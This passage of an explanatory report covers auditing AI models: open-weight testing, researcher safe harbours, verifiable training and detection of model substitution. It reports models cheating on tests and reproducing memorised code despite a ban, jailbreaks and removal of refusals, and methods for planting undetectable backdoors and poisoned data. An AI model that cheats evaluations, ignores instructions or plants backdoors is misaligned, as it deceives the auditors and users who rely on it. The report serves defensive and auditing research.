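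Such a comparison depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Suppose a tester runs two models through 25 scenarios, the same number of times each, and finds that one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 4%. The second model's cheating might all have come from one scenario in which it cheated every time. If the tester had left that scenario out, the second model could have had the better score.

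Cheating also makes an auditor's other results harder to trust. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. It reviewed a set of successful runs and found that remembering the original code had helped the model in about 80% of them. This broke no rules, but it meant the test partly measured memory. In a separate test, Irregular expressly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code.

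When auditors publish their test questions, others can repeat the test, but the questions may end up in the next model's training data. CAISI avoided this risk by keeping PortBench private, so nobody outside CAISI can check its PortBench scores.

### What a downloaded model leaves out

Anyone may test an open-weight model, but few people can do it well. GLM-5.3 Flash, a version of the model that Z.ai has also published, has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes three of them. A good gaming computer has about a tenth of the memory required. People can rent the chips, but they also need to know how to test a model, and someone has to build the tests. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20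 machines and a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

The weights do not include the filters, standing instructions and tools of a commercial product, so an audit of the weights may not match how the product behaves. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as it would run if someone downloaded it. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service, or of versions hosted by other companies, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

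A hosted service may be safer or riskier than the bare model. One host may block requests for attack code that the bare model accepts. Another may make the model less accurate by compressing it to save money, or connect it to a customer's email, where an attacker could hide instructions. CAISI ran a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. Its findings are good evidence of what a criminal could do with the downloaded file, but weaker evidence about a particular company's chatbot, so a customer of that chatbot would want someone to test it directly.

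An auditor also can't learn from the weights how people use a model. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a thousand, the harm depends on how many people ask it about their health and how many act on the answer. A company that runs the model as a service can check its logs, but an outsider can't, and there may be no central logs when people run their own copies. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. An auditor who finds a serious flaw in one of these models therefore has no list of the businesses to warn.

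### A safe harbour for researchers

Companies can also ban people who test their closed models. Their terms of service typically forbid users to bypass safeguards or request harmful material, and a safety researcher may have to do both. In 2023 and 2024 the film artist Reid Southen investigated whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. It did, and Midjourney suspended Southen's account. Researchers who expect to be suspended may choose safer topics or not report the problems they find.

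Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would agree not to sue them, which is a legal safe harbour, and not to close their accounts, which the paper calls a technical safe harbour. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and that researchers who lost their accounts should have a proper way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

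The second promise matters because lawsuits against researchers are rare, while a company can suspend an account instantly and without explanation. Many companies already gave some legal protection to people who reported ordinary security bugs, such as a way to read another customer's data. That protection often did not cover people who showed that a chatbot gave racist answers or encouraged a teenager to starve.

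*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company reporting schemes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a central body to pass reports on. A central body is useful because a trick that works against one company's model often works against its competitors' models too, and a researcher may not know whom to tell.

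OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting schemes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to relax terms of service that would forbid it. The promise is voluntary, so a researcher has to check which companies have made it and for which products.

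The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from the US copyright law against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that researchers' main difficulty was companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. The office reviews such exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

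Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for running tests or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing users' private data and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access to, so it may not protect someone with an ordinary paid account.

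### The price of open weights

Criminals can download open weights as easily as auditors can, and the release is permanent. Auditors can therefore return to the same model years later, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model before anyone repeats a test. Customers can also keep using a model that works for them, whatever happens to its developer. But the developer can no longer stop misuse that it discovers later.

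A developer could allow a lot of uninvited scrutiny without publishing its model's weights. Thiel needed no model, only LAION's list of addresses, and testers with a paid account can measure how often a closed model cheats. However, auditors could not run a closed model on their own servers.

A malicious user will remove a model's safeguards first. Zingg and colleagues note that further training can strip out a model's refusals cheaply. Nobody can make someone running a private copy keep a filter on, either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. The exact percentage matters little for someone who has the weights and can remove the refusals altogether. CAISI makes the same point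 about its own GLM-5.2 results, which show only how easily people could misuse the model through prompts.

Flaws in language models are also difficult to repair. A software maker can fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update, but Zingg and colleagues argue that language models have no equally simple and reliable repair. Quick methods, such as a little more safety training or trying to make the model forget something, tend not to last, and a thorough repair may require retraining the model at great expense. Even then, the old copies remain, and the people most likely to misuse the flaw have the least reason to switch to the new version.

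When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to an Axios article of the same day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that trusted security firms took part in the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking, and can keep that requirement for as long as they like. Two weeks is enough time to find some faults, but once Z.ai releases the weights, it has no more control than if it had not waited.

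#### How much does a release add?

Defenders of open weights reply that listing a model's possible misuses proves very little, because criminals could already do many of these things with a search engine, a closed model or an older open one. They argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess this. The assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how good the existing defences are, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse and asks how easily defenders could adapt. The paper reviews earlier studies of misuse and finds that most skipped some of these steps.

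The reply is a good answer to vague alarm. CAISI found, for instance, that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. But the test did not measure whether the answers were correct or contained more than a textbook would, so it can't show that the release made a biological attack more likely.

There is now better evidence on hacking, and it is less favorable to the case for open weights. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. To judge what the release added for criminals, it is fairer to compare GLM-5.2 with the best model they could already run without restrictions. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, but it can refuse to help, and Anthropic can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it.

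GLM-5.3 was a substantial step by that comparison, if the Japanese institute is right that it doubled its predecessor's ability to write attack code. Smaller steps can add up to an equally large increase. In July Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks, on which GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. Someone who compares each release only with the one before may accept every one, and after a year face a risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

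Evidence from actual crime was more reassuring in mid-2026. Criminals were already buying fraud chatbots and stolen access to closed models, and GLM-5.2 let them run something similar themselves. But one researcher told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in use was poor, because few criminals had the skill to get the most from the models. That was two months before GLM-5.3 came out. Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Kimi K3 broke into a simulated network in one attempt out of ten, but the network had no defenders and had deliberately been built with a way in.

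A model that is good at hacking can greatly help defenders as well as attackers, Axios reports, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Which side gains more from a release depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic says that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind was available five months later. Attackers could then download that model for free and use it to look for any flaws that were still unrepaired.

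## Does publishing weights, data and code prove how a model was made?

Someone who downloads an open-source program can check whether it was built from the published source code. People write source code as readable text, and a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published code under controlled conditions and compare the result with the downloaded file, bit by bit. If the two match, the program came from that code. Many people can also read the code, so a developer who hides something malicious in it runs a real risk of a reviewer noticing.

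In practice, reviewers miss many bugs in open code. Zingg and colleagues note that some have survived for years, and that one study found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws. Still, a reviewer who finds a bug can often work out its cause and send the project a fix. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this for a model released without its training data, because they can't predict how their fix would change its behaviour.

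Zingg and colleagues reject the comparison with open-source software even for fully transparent models, which resemble it much more closely than other models do. Their main reason is that nobody can normally repeat the training exactly to confirm where the weights came from. The data is also too large to read, and people can't tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Faults are also harder to repair than in software.

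### What the user still takes on trust

Zingg and colleagues compare the position of a user in three cases, here in shortened form:

| | Closed model | Fully transparent model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user takes on trust | The developer trained the model safely, planted nothing harmful in it, serves the model it advertises and won't change its behaviour in an update | The weights came from the published data and code, and the data contains no hidden backdoor | The code is complete, the reviewers were thorough, and the build tools and borrowed components are sound |
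| What the user can check | Answers to the user's own questions | Answers, weights, data and code, plus an approximate repeat of part of the training | The source code, how it runs in tests, and an exact match between code and program |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the model's behaviour normal and pass any required tests | Also hide the change in the published files | Disguise malicious code from reviewers and tests, or hide it in the build tools |

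Transparency helps users. Someone who runs the published weights knows the developer can't quietly swap the model for another, which is a worry with an online service. Users can also search the published data for questions from a well-known test, to see whether the developer trained the model on the answers.

But this search is reliable only if the weights were trained on the published data, and publishing both doesn't prove that they were. A developer who trained on the test questions could leave them out of the published data. The search would then find nothing, and the user would wrongly trust the model's score. A government auditor has the same problem. Zingg and colleagues warn that an official who inspects the weights, data and code, but can't verify that the data and code produced the weights, may be approving material that the developer never used.

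### Why two honest runs give different models

Computers store most of the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every calculation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

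- **(100 + 0.4) + 0.4.** The first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which rounds to 100.
- **100 + (0.4 + 0.4).** The small numbers add up to 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Neither answer is a mistake. The chips that train models split long sums among thousands of small processing units, then combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip's design. Real rounding errors are much smaller than those in this example. But each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so the differences carry over and the weights of the two runs grow further apart.

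*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of different results on different machines. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Chips also differ in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero and in which random numbers they generate from the same starting value. Most training software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

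An auditor who retrains a model from the published data and code will get different weights from the developer's, even if the developer was honest. The auditor could accept a near match, but a dishonest developer might be able to plant a backdoor in weights that still nearly match. Few auditors could afford to retrain a large model anyway.

### A few documents among hundreds of millions

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned documents to the training data, and a few may be enough. Donaghy and colleagues cite research which found that attackers need nearly the same number of poisoned samples for a large dataset as for a small one, so a bigger dataset gives little protection.

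It also makes the poison harder to find. The collection behind OPEN-1B, a fairly small model, contains 332 million documents. Reading one a minute without a break would take more than 600 years. Software can search much faster if it has something to match against, as PhotoDNA did with the illegal images in LAION-5B, but nobody has a list of poisoned documents. Attackers can also encrypt what they want the model to learn, or plant a behaviour without its text appearing in the data.

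Some of the data may come from another model. NVIDIA used model-written answers to train Nemotron on mathematics and coding. Zingg and colleagues point out that a model can inherit traits from the one that wrote its training data, so a fully transparent model can pick up a bias from a closed one without its developer knowing. If someone finds a poisoned document in the data, the developer can say that a stranger posted it on the web, and that may well be true.

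#### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a perfect backdoor detector could exist even in theory. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the amount requested to get the loan approved.

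If the bank can only submit inputs to the program and see its outputs, the company can add such a backdoor to any model with a digital signature, the method computers use to check that a software update is genuine. The program behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered program differs from the original.

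Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can hide a backdoor in some models even when the bank has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To tell the tampered model from an honest one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Access to everything therefore doesn't guarantee detection. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model by the same method.

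Many attackers plant a backdoor by taking a set of examples and attaching the bad response to those that fit a secret rule. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) found that if the rule enters training only in this way, a defender who has the weights and as many sorted examples as the attacker used can work out the rule by running the attacker's training method on those examples. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

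However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't supply. Adversarial testing or an attack may reveal some, but an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has none to learn from. The limit also doesn't apply to a developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. An auditor could catch either by repeating the training exactly.

### OPEN-1B

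Researchers have been working on ways to repeat training runs exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports identical training runs on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million weights. In September 2026 Gensyn, a company that provides model-training services, released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can replay. This release is the strongest reply so far to the argument that transparency can't prove how a model was made.

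Gensyn removed the sources of disagreement. Its software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same fixed order on every chip, even where another order would be faster. If chips handle a number differently, RepOps makes them all handle it the way the least capable chip does. The machines that shared the work also combined their results in a fixed order.

The training data forms a single stream whose order doesn't depend on how many machines read it. All random choices come from one published starting value, 42. This leaves a developer almost no freedom to tamper with the random numbers in the way Goldwasser and colleagues describe, provided somebody also checks the generator.

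For every training step, Gensyn recorded a hash, which is a short code computed from the data, the weights and the other numbers that the step used. Changing a single bit would almost certainly change the hash. An audit of one step works like this:

1. The auditor downloads a snapshot of the model from before the step. Gensyn published one for every 100 steps, so the auditor may have to replay a few dozen steps to reach the right one.
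2. The audit program finds the exact text that the model saw in that step.
3. It carries out, one after another, the calculations that Gensyn's 48 chips did at the same time.
4. The auditor compares the resulting hash with the published one.

The program runs on ordinary processors, gaming cards and Apple computers. A typical step took the 48 chips 28 seconds, so it would take one such chip about 22 minutes and a laptop much longer. All 80,957 steps in the run would take one such chip about three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps and pool their results.

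#### What the proof costs

Gensyn's method was 5.2 times slower than well-optimised standard software on the six machines Gensyn used, and 6.8 times slower on one machine. These figures exclude the time spent computing hashes, about six seconds a step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, about 6.7 times slower than the standard software, which processed 1,136,000 without hashes. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all the hashing time by moving the calculation onto the chips that do the training.

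A slower method means less training for the same money. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the similar model OLMo 2 1B received. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo. OPEN-1B is also tiny by current standards; GLM-5.3 Flash has about 200 times as many weights. A developer racing its competitors is unlikely to accept a sixfold slowdown unless customers or a regulator insist on it.

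Auditors also depend on Gensyn's tools. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, and auditors who can't read and rebuild it would be using the developer's own software to check the developer. An independent program that produced the same hashes would be more convincing.

### How many steps must auditors replay?

If a developer secretly alters one step of a 100,000-step training run and auditors replay 10,000 steps chosen at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the altered step.

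They do much better if the developer altered many steps. Each altered step has about a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that auditors catch at least one of *k* altered steps is roughly

1 − 0.9^k

The chance of detection is 65% for ten altered steps and over 99% for fifty, so a clever cheat would alter as few steps as possible. For most of OPEN-1B's training, each step processed 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents of average length. A few hundred poisoned documents would easily fit into one step, although the model might not learn a lasting backdoor from seeing them only once.

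Auditors can be certain of finding a single altered step only if they replay every step. If 100,000 volunteers each picked one of 100,000 steps at random, they would miss about 37% of the steps because many would pick the same ones, so someone has to assign the steps. A developer could also sign up under false names and approve the step it altered, so several auditors with no connection to one another should check each step.

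With exact replay, one honest auditor can expose a mismatch without having to be trusted or outvote other auditors, because anyone else can replay that step and see the same result.

### What a perfect replay leaves open

Even if auditors replay every step and every hash matches, they have shown only that the developer made the model as declared. Donaghy and colleagues accept that this doesn't remove a model's biases, but they say an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That seems too strong, because the auditor knows exactly which documents the model was trained on but can't tell from hundreds of millions of documents what it learned.

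A replay would expose a developer who slipped in undeclared text to create a backdoor, but not a backdoor created by poisoned text in the declared data. Gensyn took its data from four public collections, relied mostly on their publishers' filters and added three simple ones of its own. If a stranger had planted poisoned pages on the web before those publishers gathered them, OPEN-1B could have learned a backdoor from them and still passed a complete audit.

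OPEN-1B is also a base model, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training shapes how a chatbot behaves toward users, so an auditor of a finished product would need records of it as well.

Many people also run compressed copies made by someone other than the developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) counts such a copy as verifiable only if an outsider can recompute exactly the same file from what its maker disclosed. Even a perfect audit of the original gives little information about a copy that fails this test.

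### Other ways to prove how a model was trained

Exact replay requires the developer to publish everything and auditors to do a lot of work. Other methods reduce one or both of these demands, but the user usually has to trust something else.

#### Spot checks during training

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots and records during an ordinary training run, and a verifier repeats parts of the run. The verifier has to accept near matches because of rounding differences, and a dishonest developer can exploit this allowance. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on, and Donaghy and colleagues add that it could miss a backdoor planted with only a few examples.

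*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check a training run as it happens. A separate program records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, and about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, must be run again to confirm the result. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights this way took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. The developer can keep the training data private and still show that a particular test was not in it, which would settle the worry that the model had seen the test questions during training.

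In experiments, the method almost always caught undeclared text when there was enough of it to poison a model. But the researchers had spread that text evenly through the run. If a developer altered only one step, replaying 1% of the steps would have about a 1% chance of catching it. The developer also owns the computer that runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard to forge, and they state that they assume the developer can't forge it.

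#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm the result of a calculation without seeing the private numbers that went into it. The developer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights and data without revealing them, and then produces a proof that each training step followed the rules. The user has to trust only the cryptography, not the developer, the auditors or the hardware.

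Such proofs can be very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for a model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B had would take more than two years, even for this model, which is about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B. Estimates vary widely, and Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs less than a second per step for a model about the size of Kaizen's, but they still consider such methods too slow for practical use.

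The computation is more manageable when someone only adapts an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the original weights stay fixed and training changes only a small add-on. Proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on, and a laptop checked the final proof in under a fifth of a second. A customer could use this to confirm how a supplier had adapted a model, but not how the original developer had trained it.

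A developer can also prove something about the finished model instead of its training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) uses this distinction to classify the methods. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored on them. Because the questions come after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to suit them.

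They estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, however long the training lasted. They reached these figures by timing the main parts of the calculation on artificial numbers and adding up the results, not by running a complete proof for a real model. The method would let a company with a secret model prove a test result to an outsider, but it would not show where the model came from.

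#### Attested hardware

Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. The chip records a hash of the training program when it starts, and the program adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The chip signs this report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A user with the published files can check whether they match the signed report.

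The user now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer, and hope that nobody has found a way into the sealed area. Zingg and colleagues report that people have used the method only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. They expect these limits to ease because newer NVIDIA chips for training AI have their own sealed areas. The full check works for the general public only if the developer publishes the data, code and weights, so the method would make publishing them considerably more valuable.

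| Method | What the user must trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (OPEN-1B) | Enough independent auditors, and the replay software | Training 5 to 7 times slower, plus the auditors' computing | 1.61 billion weights |
| Proof-of-learning | That the developer has not exploited the allowance for near matches | Repeating part of the training | Not reliable for leading models |
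| Training Witnesses | A checking program on the developer's own computer | Training up to 1.19 times slower | 2.02 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The cryptography | From under a second to 15 minutes per step | About 10 million weights |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security | Depends on the hardware | Small models and fine-tuning |

None of these methods yet works for the most capable models. Businesses that use open-weight models still have to rely mostly on the developer's word about how it trained them.

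### Does openness deter cheating anyway?

Supporters of openness can reply that even without proof, the small risk of exposure that comes with publishing everything may be enough to keep a developer honest. Zingg and colleagues doubt this because nobody can easily rebuild a model and compare it with the published one, whereas anyone can do this with open-source software.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the deterrent weakens. For a developer who cares only about money, cheating is worthwhile if

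gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

With a 10% chance of exposure, the loss must be more than ten times the gain to deter the developer, and with a 1% chance, more than a hundred times. For a poisoned document, exposure is less likely than discovery because the developer can blame a stranger on the web. If auditors have a 10% chance of finding the document and a 20% chance of then showing who planted it, the chance of exposure is 2%.

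Openness probably still deters some cheating. Published files stay available, so detection tools developed later could expose a developer who cheated. Everyone who worked on the training would also have to keep quiet about a false account of it. And the training pipeline is mostly ordinary code, which reviewers can read. Researchers have already found malicious code in the scripts that came with some models on Hugging Face, so anyone who hides something in the code runs a real risk of being caught.

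The deterrent is therefore strongest against cheating that leaves traces in readable code, and weakest against hidden changes to the data or weights. It does not prevent honest mistakes, such as failing to notice that someone else has poisoned a public dataset. Zingg and colleagues worry that users will overlook these differences and feel safer than they should.

Exact replay would make the deterrent much stronger. Auditors would be more likely to find an undeclared change, and a stranger on the web can't cause a training step to differ from its published hash. A faulty chip could, so the developer should get a chance to explain a mismatch. But a developer has to choose the slower training method that exact replay requires before training starts, and one that intends to cheat has a strong incentive not to.

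## Can customers test the models they buy?

Most customers send requests to an endpoint, an online address where a provider runs a model for them, and pay for the text that comes back. Even if a developer could prove exactly how it trained a model, these customers would still have to find out whether the provider was serving that model and whether it was good enough for their work.

### Is this the model I am paying for?

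Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and resellers also sell access to closed models such as Claude. Any of these sellers can cut costs by model substitution, which means answering requests with a different, usually cheaper, model than the one advertised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may also switch models because the advertised one is overloaded.

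Substitution is much harder to detect if the provider does it only some of the time. If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much to run, using it for 10% of requests lowers the provider's running costs by 8%, and nine replies in ten are still genuine. A customer can't detect the switch from one reply, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice and a cheaper model often gives a good answer.

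At least some unofficial resellers seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey in which about 46% of unofficial resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

#### The obvious checks

A customer can ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues tried this and found that models usually gave the right family name but not the right size. A hidden instruction often made Google's Gemma identify itself as Meta's Llama.

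They also trained programs to recognise a model by its writing style. The programs worked well on unrelated models but did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. Benchmark scores were little help either. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a widely used set of exam questions, and a compressed copy scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

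A customer could try to test a provider's model by comparing its replies with those of a local copy. Even with randomness switched off, the two sets of replies never matched exactly across 100 questions, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Statistical comparisons of large batches of replies worked better for some models, but they lost nearly all their power to detect a compressed copy when it supplied only 20% of the replies.

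Better evidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. But the provider has to supply these probabilities, and in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, did not. A dishonest provider could also supply genuine probabilities whenever it suspected an audit.

#### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that handles occasional substitution much better. The API needs to return only the text of its replies, but the customer must also have the weights of the model the provider claims to be serving.

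Testing a model is difficult mainly because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose a temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Some also discourage repetition or add a system prompt, usually without telling the customer. These choices change the text the model produces, so a test based on one standard way of running it will wrongly flag honest providers.

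API-TAIL has four steps:

1. The customer runs the claimed model over each reply and notes the probability it gives to each word. A word's surprisal is −ln(probability), which is high for unlikely words. The model's probabilities also show what surprisal to expect at that point on average (H) and how much it should vary (the variance, σ²). Adding these up over the whole reply gives its score:

   z = Σ(surprisal − H) / √(Σσ²)

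2. The customer repeats the scoring at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the one that brings the total for all N replies closest to zero:

   T̂ = the T that minimises |z₁(T) + z₂(T) + … + z_N(T)|

3. The customer counts the replies that still look odd at that temperature:

   K = number of replies with z(T̂) > 3

4. The customer compares K with a threshold, τ, and flags the endpoint if K > τ. To set τ, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 ways that an honest provider might. For each one they found the count that 95% of simulated honest audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these counts.

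Suppose, for example, that the claimed model picks a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time at every point in a 30-word reply. It will use three rare words on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.64. A reply with three rare words scores 0. A reply with eight rare words scores (8 − 3) / 1.64, which is just over 3, so it counts as odd.

Suppose an honest provider uses a higher temperature, at which rare words come up 20% of the time. Its replies contain six rare words on average, and about a quarter of the replies would count as odd if the customer skipped the second step, adjusting the temperature. After the adjustment, the customer expects six rare words, and a reply needs 13 to count as odd. The adjustment helps a provider that substitutes one reply in ten much less, because the customer has to fit a single temperature to the whole batch, and most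 of the batch is genuine.

#### How well it works

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two open-weight models. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 0.069, and all but three endpoints had rates below 0.01. A customer who audited the worst endpoint every month for a year would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.931^12), so a single alarm is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

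To measure detection, they mixed real replies from cheaper or older models into batches from the claimed model. The table gives the chance of detecting the mixture when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
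| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In 13 of the 16 settings, the chance of detection was at least 0.69. Two earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected neither of the main substitutes on short replies. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in provider charges and used two to eight minutes of computing time on one specialised chip.

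The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. On long replies from the developer's platform, API-TAIL never detected it when it answered 10% of requests, and had a 0.07 chance of detecting it when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from another provider, so how a provider runs a substitute can hide it almost completely.

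A flag doesn't prove substitution either. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues count some compressed copies as honest service, so a customer who has paid for the uncompressed model may get no warning. Because they built the mixtures themselves, the detection rates may not hold for a provider trying to avoid detection.

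Such a provider would have trouble recognising the audit, though, because API-TAIL works on ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, with one reply to each request. A customer could probably use replies to its own past requests, provided it calibrated the threshold on similar requests, so the provider would see no special audit traffic.

#### Why the check needs open weights

Without the weights, the customer can't work out how likely each word was. Some providers report the model's 20 most likely words at each point, but these are a poor replacement. When Mei and colleagues used only the top 20, detection of the main Qwen substitute on long replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08, because the words that reveal a substitute are often very unlikely under the claimed model.

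Published weights also let customers check the developer's own service. The 26 honest endpoints included one that Qwen's developer ran. If a developer publishes a model's weights and later serves something cheaper under the same name, customers can compare it with the original. They can do this without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Most customers will still need help with the hardware and set-up, even though both models in the study are small enough to score on a single chip. An auditing firm could do the work for many customers at once. Ideally, it would use the customers' own accounts, since a provider can choose which model to serve based on who is asking.

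#### Checking a closed model

Customers who buy access to Claude or GPT through a reseller don't have the model's weights, so they can't use them to score the replies. They can instead compare the reseller's endpoint with one they trust, normally the developer's own.

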